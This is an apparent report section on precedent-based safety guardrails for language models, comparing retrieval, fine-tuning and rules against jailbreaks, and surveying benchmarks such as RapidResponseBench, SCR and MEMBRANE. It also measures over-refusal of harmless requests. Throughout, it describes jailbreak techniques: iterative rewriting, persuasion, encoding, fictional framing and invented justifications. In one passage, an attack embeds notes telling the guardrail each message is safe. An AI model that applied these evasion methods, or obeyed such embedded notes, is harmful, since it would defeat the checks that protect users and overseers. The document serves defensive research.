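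The strict model may suit a chain of command. One proposal in the legal research applies it only between courts of different rank, so a lower court has less freedom to distinguish a higher court's decisions than the higher court itself has. An operator could similarly make the automated guardrail follow the policy team's rulings strictly and leave exceptions to the policy team.

### When precedents conflict

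Horty's models assume that past decisions are consistent with one another. A set of cases is inconsistent if one decision implies that some reason outweighs another and a different decision implies the reverse.

Suppose a second moderator blocks a request for a staff-training phishing example that includes warning notes and an invented company name. This request had more in its favour than the one in the training case, which another moderator allowed. If someone now repeats the training case's request, the system must allow it to follow the training case and block it to follow the second moderator's decision.

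An operator can find such contradictions by comparing the factor sets of past cases, without using a language model. Any large store of cases probably contains many contradictions. The *UnsafeBench* annotators, for example, seem to have disagreed on about a third of images.

Courts settle these conflicts first by rank and then by date. In common-law systems, the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail, as Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) explain in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*. Their example is based on the civil courts of England and Wales, where the Supreme Court ranks highest, followed by the Court of Appeal, the High Court and then about 170 county courts. County court decisions bind nobody, and a new High Court decision can't displace an older one by the Supreme Court.

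Some precedents are excluded before this comparison, either because a court with the necessary power has overruled them or because the court that decided them overlooked a precedent that bound it. Lawyers call the second kind of decision per incuriam. In the version of the model in *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024), a court may disregard its own per incuriam decisions but must still follow those of a higher court.

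Di Florio and colleagues prove that ranking by court and then by date gives a single answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two precedents from the highest court involved are simultaneous. They suggest treating decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, because the later court would not have had time to read the earlier one's reasons. If two simultaneous decisions from that highest court conflict, the rule can't choose between them.

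A precedent store could apply the same method using the date and reviewer fields in its case records. Rulings by the policy team might rank above those of senior moderators, and labels from contractors or models might not be binding at all. The operator would need accurate dates, because thousands of old cases imported under a single date could tie with one another. A half-life like the one in Moderation API's casebook favours recent cases, but on its own could let a run of new decisions by junior moderators outweigh an older ruling from the policy team.

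The rule on per incuriam decisions is also worth copying. If a policy-team ruling seems to contradict earlier cases, the guardrail should follow the ruling and alert the team. Otherwise, the guardrail would in effect overrule the people who are supposed to control it.

### Why similarity is not enough

Cosine similarity between two cases is the same in both directions, but in the result model one case can bind another without the reverse being true. A decision to block the bank email requires the system to block the version with a fake login page, but a decision to block the version with the login page wouldn't settle the bank email, which is less harmful.

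A similarity score also doesn't show whether a difference favours blocking or allowing a request. Adding "include a fake login page" to the bank request might lower its similarity to the original by the same amount as adding "include notes on the warning signs". The first addition strengthens the argument for blocking, while the second weakens it.

Ranking by similarity can leave out the precedent that should decide the case. If a user hides the bank request inside a long message about marketing, the message's embedding may be closer to marketing cases. An operator who wants binding precedents should therefore retrieve more cases than a vote would need, then compare their factors with those of the request.

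The theory also provides a test for guardrails that don't use factors. Liu and colleagues prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier can reproduce all of them while obeying one condition: adding factors that favour an outcome, or removing factors that oppose it, never changes that outcome. A tester can take a request that the guardrail blocks, add a detail that makes it worse, and check that the guardrail still blocks it. If the guardrail allows the worse request, at least one of the two decisions is wrong.

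### Extracting factors from a request

Legal experts identified CATO's factors by hand. They can't do this for every request a guardrail receives, so a language model would have to read each request and list its factors.

Some evidence suggests that even small models have the necessary information. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect each of the 26 CATO factors from the hidden states of three open models, then tested them on new passages. The classifiers ranked passages with a factor above passages without it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

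But a classifier that used only individual words and adjacent word pairs did nearly as well. A language model had written each passage, two to four sentences long, to express a particular factor. The test therefore can't show whether the models recognise the factor itself or just the usual wording. This matters for a guardrail because jailbreaks often replace the usual wording.

Zhang and Ashley also searched for single internal features that track each factor. In two of the three models, the same feature was the best match for both "the information was available from public sources" and "the plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum". It probably responds to publicity in general. The two factors are legally different because only the second involves something the plaintiff did.

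If a model judges each of 26 factors correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right only 59% of the time. Many of these errors won't change the decision, but a single one can. If the model misses "real target" in a copy of the bank request, the bank case no longer forces the system to block the request. If it misses "warning notes" in a copy of the training request, the training case no longer protects the user.

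Users can also invent factors. Under the result and reason models, one new factor in favor of allowing a request is enough to escape a precedent for blocking it, so an attacker only has to write "this is for staff training". An operator can count only facts that the system can verify, such as whether the email contains warning notes or the account belongs to a security company. It also helps to send cases that precedent leaves open to a further check instead of allowing them by default. The strict model closes this loophole but also blocks honest trainers.

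Once the factors are known, someone has to decide which differences between the cases matter. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested this decision in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, using pairs of invented trade-secret cases, each with four factors. They counted a factor as a distinction if a lawyer could use it to argue that the precedent should not control the new case.

The researchers also gave the models a hierarchy linking factors to broader concerns. A lawyer can downplay a distinction if another factor in the new case relates to the same concern. For example, a request might differ from the bank case because the email isn't ready to send, but also ask for a list of customers' addresses. Both factors affect how easily the user could carry out the attack, so the difference may not matter much. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent can't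 downplay it.

| Task | Accuracy of five reasoning models |
|---|---|
| List all distinctions | 100% |
| Judge whether one distinction can be emphasised or downplayed | 64.82–92.09% |
| List all significant distinctions | 11.46–33.99% |

GPT-5 had the highest score on the second task. On the last task, one missing or extra factor made the whole answer wrong. Stronger models have come out since. A guardrail doesn't need a language model for this step. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correct answers with an ordinary program that applied their rules, and an operator could do the same, using the language model only to extract the factors.

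Choosing the list of factors is harder. In law, the dimensions that legal experts identified for the University of Washington's case repository could serve as a starting point. But a new kind of attack may depend on a feature that isn't on any list, and the system would then treat it as identical to a harmless request.

### A test of binding precedents

*Case Law Grounding* uses a looser kind of binding precedent that doesn't require factors. In the 2025 version, Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang tested it with both people and a language model. It has three steps:

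1. **Retrieve.** The system finds the 15 past cases whose embeddings are most similar to the new one.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks each case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply.
3. **Synthesise.** The system adopts the most common decision among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, the decision with the closest precedent wins. If nobody selected any precedents, the closest retrieved case decides.

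This method is a kNN vote in which the decider can exclude irrelevant past cases. The decider doesn't have to explain a selection, which saves time but leaves less to review than a judge's opinion would. The decider also sees each case's outcome while selecting, so one who wants to remove a comment could select only cases that ended in removal.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, 35 participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities they said they frequented. The correct answer was whatever the real moderators had done. In the second, 60 participants from two population groups rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Both groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one consisted of people who had also been targets of them. The correct answer was the average rating from an earlier sample of the same group, rounded to a whole number.

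For comparison, other participants used written rules, either the community's published guidelines or the instructions for rating toxicity. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, also did the task both ways, with precedents and with rules. The table shows accuracy with precedents minus accuracy with rules, in percentage points.

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | +16.7 | +23.6 |
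| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large, but the samples were small. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from one batch of ten comments, and the r/Games result from two. With five groups, a common correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. Three of the language model's gains would clearly pass, but only one of the human gains, the first group's, would come close, with a p-value of 0.010. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may apply written rules better.

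"Accuracy" here means agreement with earlier decisions by the same community or group. Precedents have an advantage on this measure because they come from the same decision-makers as the answers counted as correct, while a community's published guidelines may leave out much of what its moderators do. This advantage is why an operator who wants consistency would use precedents, but the test can't show whether the moderators' decisions were good.

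After selecting precedents, the human participants also gave a final decision, which didn't have to match the cases they had selected. In the four groups with significant gains, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions made with written rules. The participants had read the same cases and made the same selections, so the benefit seems to have come from requiring the decision to follow the selected cases.

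This supports making precedents binding, but the researchers don't report testing binding decisions directly against free ones. They compared each with rules instead. They also tested free decisions only with people, because the retrieved cases didn't all fit in the language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Current models can read far more, but it's still unclear whether binding precedents would help them as much.

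On r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, the pattern reversed. Free decisions beat rules by a significant 20.0 points, while binding ones beat them by only 3.3. Chen and Zhang suggest that the community's moderators tolerate a lot of ambiguous content, so precedents add less. Alternatively, the moderators' past decisions may have been less consistent, in which case following them closely would reproduce the inconsistencies.

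The number of retrieved cases had no consistent effect. The researchers simulated smaller windows of one, three, five and ten cases by ignoring selections further down the list. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for the first toxicity group and five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Windows of one or three gave unpredictable results. The differences between neighbouring sizes were not significant, although the researchers describe larger windows as beneficial in the paper's abstract. Starting with a fairly large window is sensible, since the selection step can remove irrelevant cases.

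### Detailed rules against example cases

Moderators on Reddit deal mostly with ordinary users, whereas *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared rules and cases when someone is trying to break the system. It studied a chatbot's own safety reasoning, not a separate guardrail, and put a few illustrative cases in the prompt instead of retrieving them from a store. It is still relevant to guardrails because it tests whether a model judges harmful requests better from rules or from examples.

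Jin and colleagues start from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. They argue that detailed rules can make a model rigid. For example, a rule against writing any cyberattack would stop the model from helping a teacher who wants students to practise an attack on a simple website hosted by the class. A set of cases could show that the target matters, and so does whether the attack could be reused.

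Three models received harmful requests under three conditions: with no safety instructions, with a detailed set of rules to reason about, and with a short set of rules accompanied by cases. The next tests used two kinds of jailbreak. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. PAP rewrites requests using a persuasion technique, which in this test was misrepresentation. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), so lower is better.

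| Model | Attack | No instructions | Detailed rules | Short rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | PAIR | 44.41% | 78.27% | 72.15% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | PAP | 19.41% | 62.30% | 55.58% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | PAIR | 33.55% | 58.51% | 55.23% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | PAP | 39.30% | 51.12% | 38.83% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 83.97% | 55.77% | 48.42% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 48.72% | 26.88% | 19.82% |

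Models were safer with cases than with detailed rules in every row. But LLaMA-3-8B was much safer with neither. On PAP, the larger LLaMA model did no better with cases than with no instructions, and on PAIR it did much worse with cases. Only Deepthought-8B, which was built to reason step by step, clearly benefited from the instructions. A model without that training may be easier to mislead when it has to discuss a deceptive request before refusing it.

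The version with cases also had much shorter rules, so some or all of its advantage could come from leaving out the long list. Testing the short rules without cases would have separated the two effects.

The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the practical lesson still applies. An operator who adds precedents to a prompt should test the same model under attack with and without them, because precedents can do better than a long policy even when both make the model less safe.

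Training on cases worked better than training on rules. Jin and colleagues built training sets from the same 500 harmful requests and fine-tuned two of the models on reasoning about either detailed rules or cases. Under PAIR, LLaMA-3-8B's ASR fell from 44.41% to 38.02% with rules and 30.48% with cases. Deepthought-8B's ASR fell much less, from 83.97% to 79.92% with rules and 78.64% with cases. Training Deepthought-8B only to refuse the same requests lowered its ASR to 51.44%, but also made it refuse many harmless requests.

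The researchers' full method, CADA, extends this approach with reinforcement learning. The model writes its own reasoning about harmful requests, and training rewards it for refusing them and for reasoning well. Like CHAIRO, the trained model does not look up past cases, so nothing binds it to decide similar requests the same way.

### The arguments for precedents and for rules

Caputo sets out the broader argument for precedent in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular outcome. For example, they may agree that an online service should treat children differently from adults but disagree about whether the reason is safety, parental authority or something else. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. A store of agreed outcomes could guide an AI system without anyone having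 to settle the deeper disagreement.

Past cases also make vague words more specific. A developer can tell a model to be fair, but the model then has to rely on whatever "fair" meant in its training data. Caputo notes that Anthropic's researchers found this problem when they trained a model on the single principle of doing what is good for humanity. The model did well on tests of harmlessness, but the researchers acknowledged that the principle left the AI to interpret it. A set of decided cases leaves the model less room for interpretation, and the people who chose the cases can examine them.

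The obvious objection to reasoning from past cases is that a case doesn't show which of its features matter. Sunstein accepts that analogies require some theory of which similarities are relevant, but he replies that broad principles can be worse, because a judge can use them to justify almost anything. He cites *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare.

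Three other arguments favour rules. One is notice, which lets people find out in advance what the system allows. A user can read a one-page policy on phishing but not 40,000 past cases, and an operator could hardly publish a store full of working attacks and private messages. Even so, a user learns little about the difficult cases from a policy that bans "harmful" emails.

Rules are also more general than precedents. A rule against helping to steal passwords covers methods that nobody has tried yet, whereas a precedent covers only requests that resemble it in the right way. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a rule as having a core of clear applications and a vague edge. A rule can deal with the core in a few words, so collecting thousands of cases for that purpose would be wasteful. Precedents are most useful at the edge, where the words of the rule don't settle the answer.

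The last is democratic authorship, since the public can debate a list of principles before anyone applies it. Anthropic asked about a thousand people to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting 75. A precedent store grows out of many small decisions, usually by employees or contractors, and nobody votes on its overall direction. Caputo points out that public votes also have a weakness, since Anthropic's process left out principles that only a minority supported. He also criticises the University of Washington's case repository for letting experts choose which features of a case to vary, because their choice limits what the public can express. He has since begun working with the university's group.

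Caputo recommends combining principles with cases. People would first choose principles, and a language model would then generate difficult cases for them to judge. If people who had chosen different principles still agreed on a case, it would become a fixed point for later decisions. He says the proposal needs experiments.

A guardrail could divide the work in a similar way. Users could read in the written policy which factors, such as a real target or use in staff training, count for or against them. Precedents would record how moderators had weighed those factors when they conflicted. The policy would rank above the precedents, so its writers could reverse a line of decisions by changing the text, much as the US Congress can overturn a court's reading of a law by passing a new one.

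## Adding cases to stop a new jailbreak

Class-RAG improved sharply when Meta added labelled cases to its store, but an operator has to discover a new jailbreak before adding cases to stop it.

Suppose users discover that they can get the email from the bank case by asking for it as a page in a novel. To stop them, the operator goes through six steps:

1. Notice the attack, through a report from outside or a check of past conversations.
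2. Confirm that it works, and judge how much harm it could do.
3. Write the case, with the request, the label "blocked", the reason and the policy.
4. Generate variants, such as the same trick with a film script or a different crime.
5. Test the new cases on harmless traffic, including requests from people who really are writing crime novels.
6. Publish the cases to the index, the searchable list of embeddings, so that new requests can retrieve them.

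Retrieval makes it faster to patch a guardrail against a new jailbreak. An operator with a fine-tuned guardrail has to train a new version and replace the old model, while an operator with a precedent store only has to add cases. Undoing a bad patch is also faster, because the operator can delete the new cases. But retrieval doesn't help operators notice or confirm an attack, and testing the patch on harmless traffic takes just as long.

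The time saved may therefore be a small part of the total response time. Suppose it takes six days to notice an attack, one to confirm it, one to test the patch, and two to train and deploy a new model (all invented figures). Retrieval would cut the total from ten days to about eight. If the operator noticed the attack within an hour, retrieval would cut the total from about four days to about two.

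### Noticing and confirming an attack

According to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, the company pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 researchers have taken part each month since May 2025. Contractors also search the dark web for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Anthropic protects its models with trained classifiers, but an operator of a precedent store would need similar sources of new jailbreaks.

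Government testers may be a better source. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels.

An operator can also check conversations after they end, when there is time to use a slower and more accurate model. Anthropic has made this monitoring a lower priority because it didn't find the results actionable enough.

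Monitoring also fails if the system doesn't record the traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters and logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms for eleven months. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. That route stayed open for several weeks. Staff contained the problem within 90 minutes of Anthropic receiving a tip.

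Some guardrails look for new attacks automatically. The production system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* monitors live traffic for jailbreaks with a new form and for kinds of harm that its guardrail doesn't cover. The paper's test sets contain three threats of each type found this way. *GuardrailAgent* instead searches for public jailbreak datasets at a set interval, such as a week or a month, and uses their popularity as a sign of quality. Relying on popularity could delay its response to a new attack, because a dataset takes time to become popular. The system also learns from internal feedback, which may partly make up for the delay.

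After confirming that an attack works, the operator has to decide how urgently to respond. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the rating is 0 regardless of the other factors. Staff can raise a rating but not lower it, and one reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits a basic capability of the model and will take a long time to fix.

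### RapidResponseBench

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tests what an operator can do after seeing only a few examples of a new attack. The researchers, from Anthropic, New York University and the MATS research programme, built a benchmark called RapidResponseBench. It dates from November 2024 and uses models that are now old, so the percentages are out of date, but the comparison between defences is still useful.

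The benchmark has six families of attack. For each one, the researchers also prepared a variant that the defences never saw during the update.

| Attack family | Unseen variant |
|---|---|
| A language model keeps rewriting the request | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Asks the chatbot to add warnings instead of refusing | Also asks for a particular opening to the answer |
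| Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Builds up to the request over several messages | Encodes the user's messages |
| Writes the request in a code | Uses a different code |

Peng and colleagues ran each attack on 100 harmful requests to get examples for the defences. They then tested the defences against the same attack on another 100 requests, and against its variant on a third 100. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each behind the guardrail Llama Guard 2. They measured false refusals on WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT. WildChat's makers had already filtered out inappropriate content.

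They compared five defences:

| Defence | How it uses the observed attacks |
|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains Llama Guard 2 on attacks and harmless messages |
| Guard few-shot | Retrieves the five most similar attacks and adds them to Llama Guard 2's prompt |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on the embeddings of attacks and harmless messages |
| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns, then blocks any request that matches one |
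| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder about safety to the request before the chatbot receives it |

With one observed example per attack family, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6% on the same attacks and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. Regex cut the ASR by more than 93% on the same attacks but did much worse than fine-tuning on the variants, probably because a text pattern depends on exact wording.

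Guard few-shot is the closest of the five methods to a precedent store, but fine-tuning performed better. Fine-tuning had the lowest ASR on both the original attacks and the variants, and it raised the refusal rate on harmless messages the least. Peng and colleagues plot the ASR of guard few-shot without giving exact figures, but they report that guard few-shot reduced the ASR on both sets of attacks and lost less of its effect on the variants than regex or the embedding classifier did.

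Guard few-shot used a very basic form of retrieval, which may explain part of the gap. Llama Guard 2 was not trained to use retrieved cases, unlike the model in Class-RAG. All five retrieved examples were attacks, so the prompt had no examples of similar but harmless requests.

The text of an attack can also influence a guardrail that reads it. The attack that fills a prompt with harmful examples failed against Llama Guard 2 until the researchers added notes in which they told the guardrail that each message was safe. A system that retrieves such an attack as a precedent copies those notes into the guardrail's prompt. An operator could store a description of the attack instead of its full text, although this might make the case harder to retrieve.

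Fine-tuning was also a fairly small job. Peng and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in one pass through roughly 10,000 to 12,000 examples. They don't report how long this took, but Meta fine-tuned Class-RAG's model, which is about the same size, in a few GPU hours. Testing and deployment would probably cause most of the delay in an update like this.

### Generating variants of an observed attack

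All five defences relied on what Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation. They gave a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, one observed attack and a different harmful goal. The model summarised the attack's strategy, then used it to write a new attack for the new goal. The researchers generated 1,000 attacks per family this way, so "one example" means one real attack plus many generated ones.

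Adding 1,000 generated attacks per family cut fine-tuning's average ASR across the original attacks and the unseen variants from 12% to about 1.3%. The researchers kept the training set the same size by repeating the observed attacks when they had no generated ones, so the improvement came from more varied attacks rather than more training.

Adding generated attacks roughly halved the attack success rate against regex and the embedding classifier but barely helped the defence prompt. Generating more attacks helped more than using a better generator. Among generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, moving from the weakest to the strongest lowered the attack success rate against fine-tuning by about 40%, though not steadily, and did little for the other defences.

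If a precedent store contains only the observed attack, such as a request for a page from a novel, a request for a scene in a film script may be too different to match it. Adding dozens of generated variants makes it more likely that one will be close to the new request.

Some variants are harmless, however. In one of the paper's examples, the model was supposed to write an attack asking for a bomb made from household items, but it wrote a request for a device that could warn the neighbours in an emergency. A store that labels every generated request "blocked" would mislabel this one. A single mislabelled example has little influence on a model trained on thousands of others, but in a store it could be the nearest case to someone's harmless question about alarms, and a vote with k = 1 would then block that question.

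An operator should have a second model check every variant and a person check a sample of them. The source field in each variant's case record should show which observed attack the variant came from, so that the operator can withdraw the variants and keep the original.

The operator also needs new harmless cases. If the store gains 50 blocked requests for pages in a novel and no allowed ones, the system may start to block ordinary novelists. A model could write the harmless cases too, such as a request for a chapter in which a detective explains how a victim fell for a phishing email.

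RapidResponseBench doesn't test for this problem, because few ordinary WildChat messages look like jailbreaks. The harmless training messages also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have kept refusals low partly by adapting Llama Guard 2 to that dataset.

Some researchers generate attacks before anyone has used them. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a guardrail with an attacking system that keeps developing new jailbreaks, and continually trains the guardrail on them. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks, more than any other guardrail in the comparison. An operator could also add such attacks to a precedent store. The store would then cover a new jailbreak before the first real case, but only if the attacking system had already generated that jailbreak.

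### Safety Context Retrieval

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding cases instead of retraining. Its system, SCR, gives retrieved examples to the chatbot itself, as RAG-Pref does. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. The store starts with 50,000 harmful requests in plain language. When a new attack appears, the system applies that attack's disguise to a batch of other harmful requests, has a safe model write the refusals, and adds the results to the store.

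The researchers first tested how many examples the chatbot needs in its prompt. With four examples of the right kind of attack, the average attack success rate across three open models fell below 10%.

Examples that didn't match the attack helped much less. On the attack that asks for warnings instead of refusals, a fixed set of general examples lowered the average attack success rate from 53.4% to about 41%, and examples from a different jailbreak lowered it to 42.5%. The system therefore has to find the few relevant cases among tens of thousands of others.

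Retrieval worked well for two of the three attacks in the test. Once the store contained 8 to 16 examples of the attack, nearly all of the four retrieved cases were of the right type, even with 50,000 other requests in the store. Accuracy was lower for the third attack, which translates the request into another language. The researchers attribute this to multilingual prompts already in the store.

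This search was easy because the other 50,000 requests were plain, so a disguised one stood out. A store in use for a year would hold many disguised requests, some with nearly the same disguise, and might need more examples of each new attack before retrieval became reliable.

In the main test, the store held 100 examples of each kind of attack, and the researchers measured the ASR on another 100 of each. The table shows averages over the three models.

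| Attack | No defence | Fixed examples | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates the request | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Asks for warnings instead of refusals | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Hides the request in a table or program | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

SCR had the lowest ASR every time, but one in five attacks of the second kind still succeeded. On Qwen2.5-7B, about one in three did. Putting more examples in the prompt made little difference. On the two harder attacks, the average ASR was 18.5% with two examples and 16.2% with four, compared with 55.9% without a defence.

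Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that retrieval is more practical than the fine-tuning in RapidResponseBench, because frequent fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model forget earlier training. They didn't compare the two methods directly. On the two harder attacks, SCR cut the ASR by 62% and 83%, compared with an average of 99.6% for fine-tuning in RapidResponseBench. The models and the method of judging answers differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that SCR is the stronger defence. Chen, Wei and colleagues also don't report results on unseen variants, where fine-tuning cut the ASR by 93.6%.

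SCR also increased the time needed to answer a set of test questions from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds, and the embedding model took up 29 gigabytes of graphics memory. Average scores for mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, and the average for coding rose slightly. None of these tests contains harmless requests that resemble attacks. False refusals would be most likely on such requests, because every example in the store ends in a refusal.

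### When a fast patch is enough

Peng and colleagues write that an operator can rely on fast patches, instead of a guardrail that resists every attack from the start, only if it discovers jailbreaks before malicious users do much with them. This is more likely if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users.

This approach also works only if each failure does limited harm. If 200 people a day get a phishing email through a jailbreak, shortening the response time from ten days to one cuts the total from 2,000 emails to 200. But if a single answer could cause a disaster, even a patch an hour later is too late.

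Anthropic's argument about biological weapons relies partly on this condition. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days would be of limited use. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten. The company admits it can't be confident about this. Someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help, in which case patching the jailbreak the next day would achieve little.

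The third condition is that attackers don't adapt faster than the operator can respond. RapidResponseBench only partly tests this, because the researchers wrote its variants in advance rather than in response to a patch. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works could design attacks to get around it.

SCR's results on older attacks suggest that it works less well against attacks that adapt. It cut the average ASR from 34.9% to 2.5% for an attack that adds a fixed string of text to each request. Against PAIR, which adapts to the target's answers, the ASR fell only from 33.3% to 15.9%. The store contained no examples specific to either attack.

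Attackers can now automate much of this work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a system built by government testers that refined a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, gives a more recent example. By January 2026, Anthropic's defences had held out against universal jailbreaks through 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts. The next month, AISI developed a more powerful method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

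An automated attacker can try thousands of rewordings while a reviewer is still confirming the first report. Generating variants of the reported jailbreak helps the operator keep up, because each patch then covers more than the observed wording. The attacker still has an advantage, since the operator must test every patch for false refusals and the attacker needs only one version that works.

### How quickly laboratories respond

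Anthropic's 2026 publications give few response times. Its February risk report says the timing of a fix depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, what the fix would cost and how much it would affect legitimate users. The company knew of no public universal jailbreak since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025. It had fixed all but the most recent of those found privately, but the report says, without giving the number of days, that these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped".

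One delay comes from testing. Before making a significant change to its classifiers, Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty to check that the new version is robust. An operator patching a precedent store can either do this kind of testing first, which takes time, or publish the patch within minutes without it.

The best-documented patch of 2026 was for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic suspended access for all users and trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30. During those 18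 days Anthropic also reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and it doesn't report how long the patch itself took.

Adding the reported prompts to a precedent store would have been faster, but it might have caused the same false refusals. Anthropic found that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, so many legitimate requests would resemble the new cases. Anthropic makes false refusals less harmful by sending blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of leaving them unanswered. The operator of a precedent store could do the same while testing newly added cases.

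Correcting an overly strict filter can also be slow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes several weeks of work to block fewer harmless biology requests. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it. A precedent store would have avoided the retraining, but people would still have had to decide which requests to allow.

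Anthropic now plans to have a team monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It intends to start introducing preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

A precedent store seems well suited to that kind of temporary measure. The operator could block close copies of the attack within minutes by adding the observed attack and generated variants to the store, then fine-tune the guardrail on the same cases. Once the new version passed its tests, the operator could remove the variants and keep the observed attack as a precedent.

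## Revising the store without blocking harmless requests

Every patch against a jailbreak adds blocked cases to the store, and harmless requests often resemble those cases. The codebook of known attacks blocked more harmless requests as it grew, and a vote among retrieved cases does the same unless someone also adds allowed cases.

A language model that reads stored cases has the same problem. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *MEMBRANE* with the small open model Qwen3-8B. With nothing in memory, their guardrail refused 4.3% of harmless chatbot requests and 14.3% of harmless tasks for AI agents. With entries that described only when to block, it refused 13.7% and 27.3%. The attack success rate also fell, from 52.8% to 15.5% for the chatbot and from 36.2% to 18.7% for the agent, so an operator who tracked only attacks would have missed the increase in refusals. When the system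 learned each entry from a harmful request and a similar harmless one, refusals of harmless requests fell back to 3.7% and 13.2%, while the attack success rate changed by less than four points.

Storing only attacks doesn't always lead to more refusals of harmless requests. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, built a memory from successful jailbreaks alone and report no such increase as it grew. Their system first classifies the technique behind each request, such as nested role-play, and applies no rules to a request it labels benign. However, each test stream contained a single family of attacks, and the memory holds at most four rules per technique, so it probably stayed small. Hu and Hooi don't yet have a method for pruning rules or resolving conflicts between them.

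### What MEMBRANE stores

MEMBRANE comes from KAIST, a South Korean university, and the online bank KakaoBank. Its entries, called cells, each combine lessons from a harmful request and a harmless one. In one example, a user posing as an anti-poaching researcher asks where traffickers in South Africa sell elephant ivory without getting caught. The harmless request is for places to watch and photograph elephants legally. The table paraphrases the main fields of the resulting cell.

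| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Attack strategy | Persuasion |
| Requested action | Details of places and hidden channels for selling ivory |
| Harm | Practical knowledge that supports illegal activity |
| Block if | Persuasive framing is used to get operational detail about illegal activity |
| Allow if | The user wants places to watch and photograph elephants legally |

A cell for an agent also records the tool action, such as sending an email, and a condition that makes the action safe. The strategy is either "other" or one of eight listed types, which include assumed roles and encoded text. The researchers index cells by strategy so that a cell about ivory can also help against a persuasive request on another topic.

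The "allow" condition in the ivory cell nearly copies the harmless request, so it would do little to help a journalist with a real interest in wildlife trafficking. Few people would confuse a safari with ivory smuggling. The cases in a useful pair have to be more similar, like the bank case and the training case. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* applies this idea to training data. When it trains its guardrail on a new category of harm, such as help with gambling, every harmless example has to be on the same topic, such as a request for material that discourages gambling.

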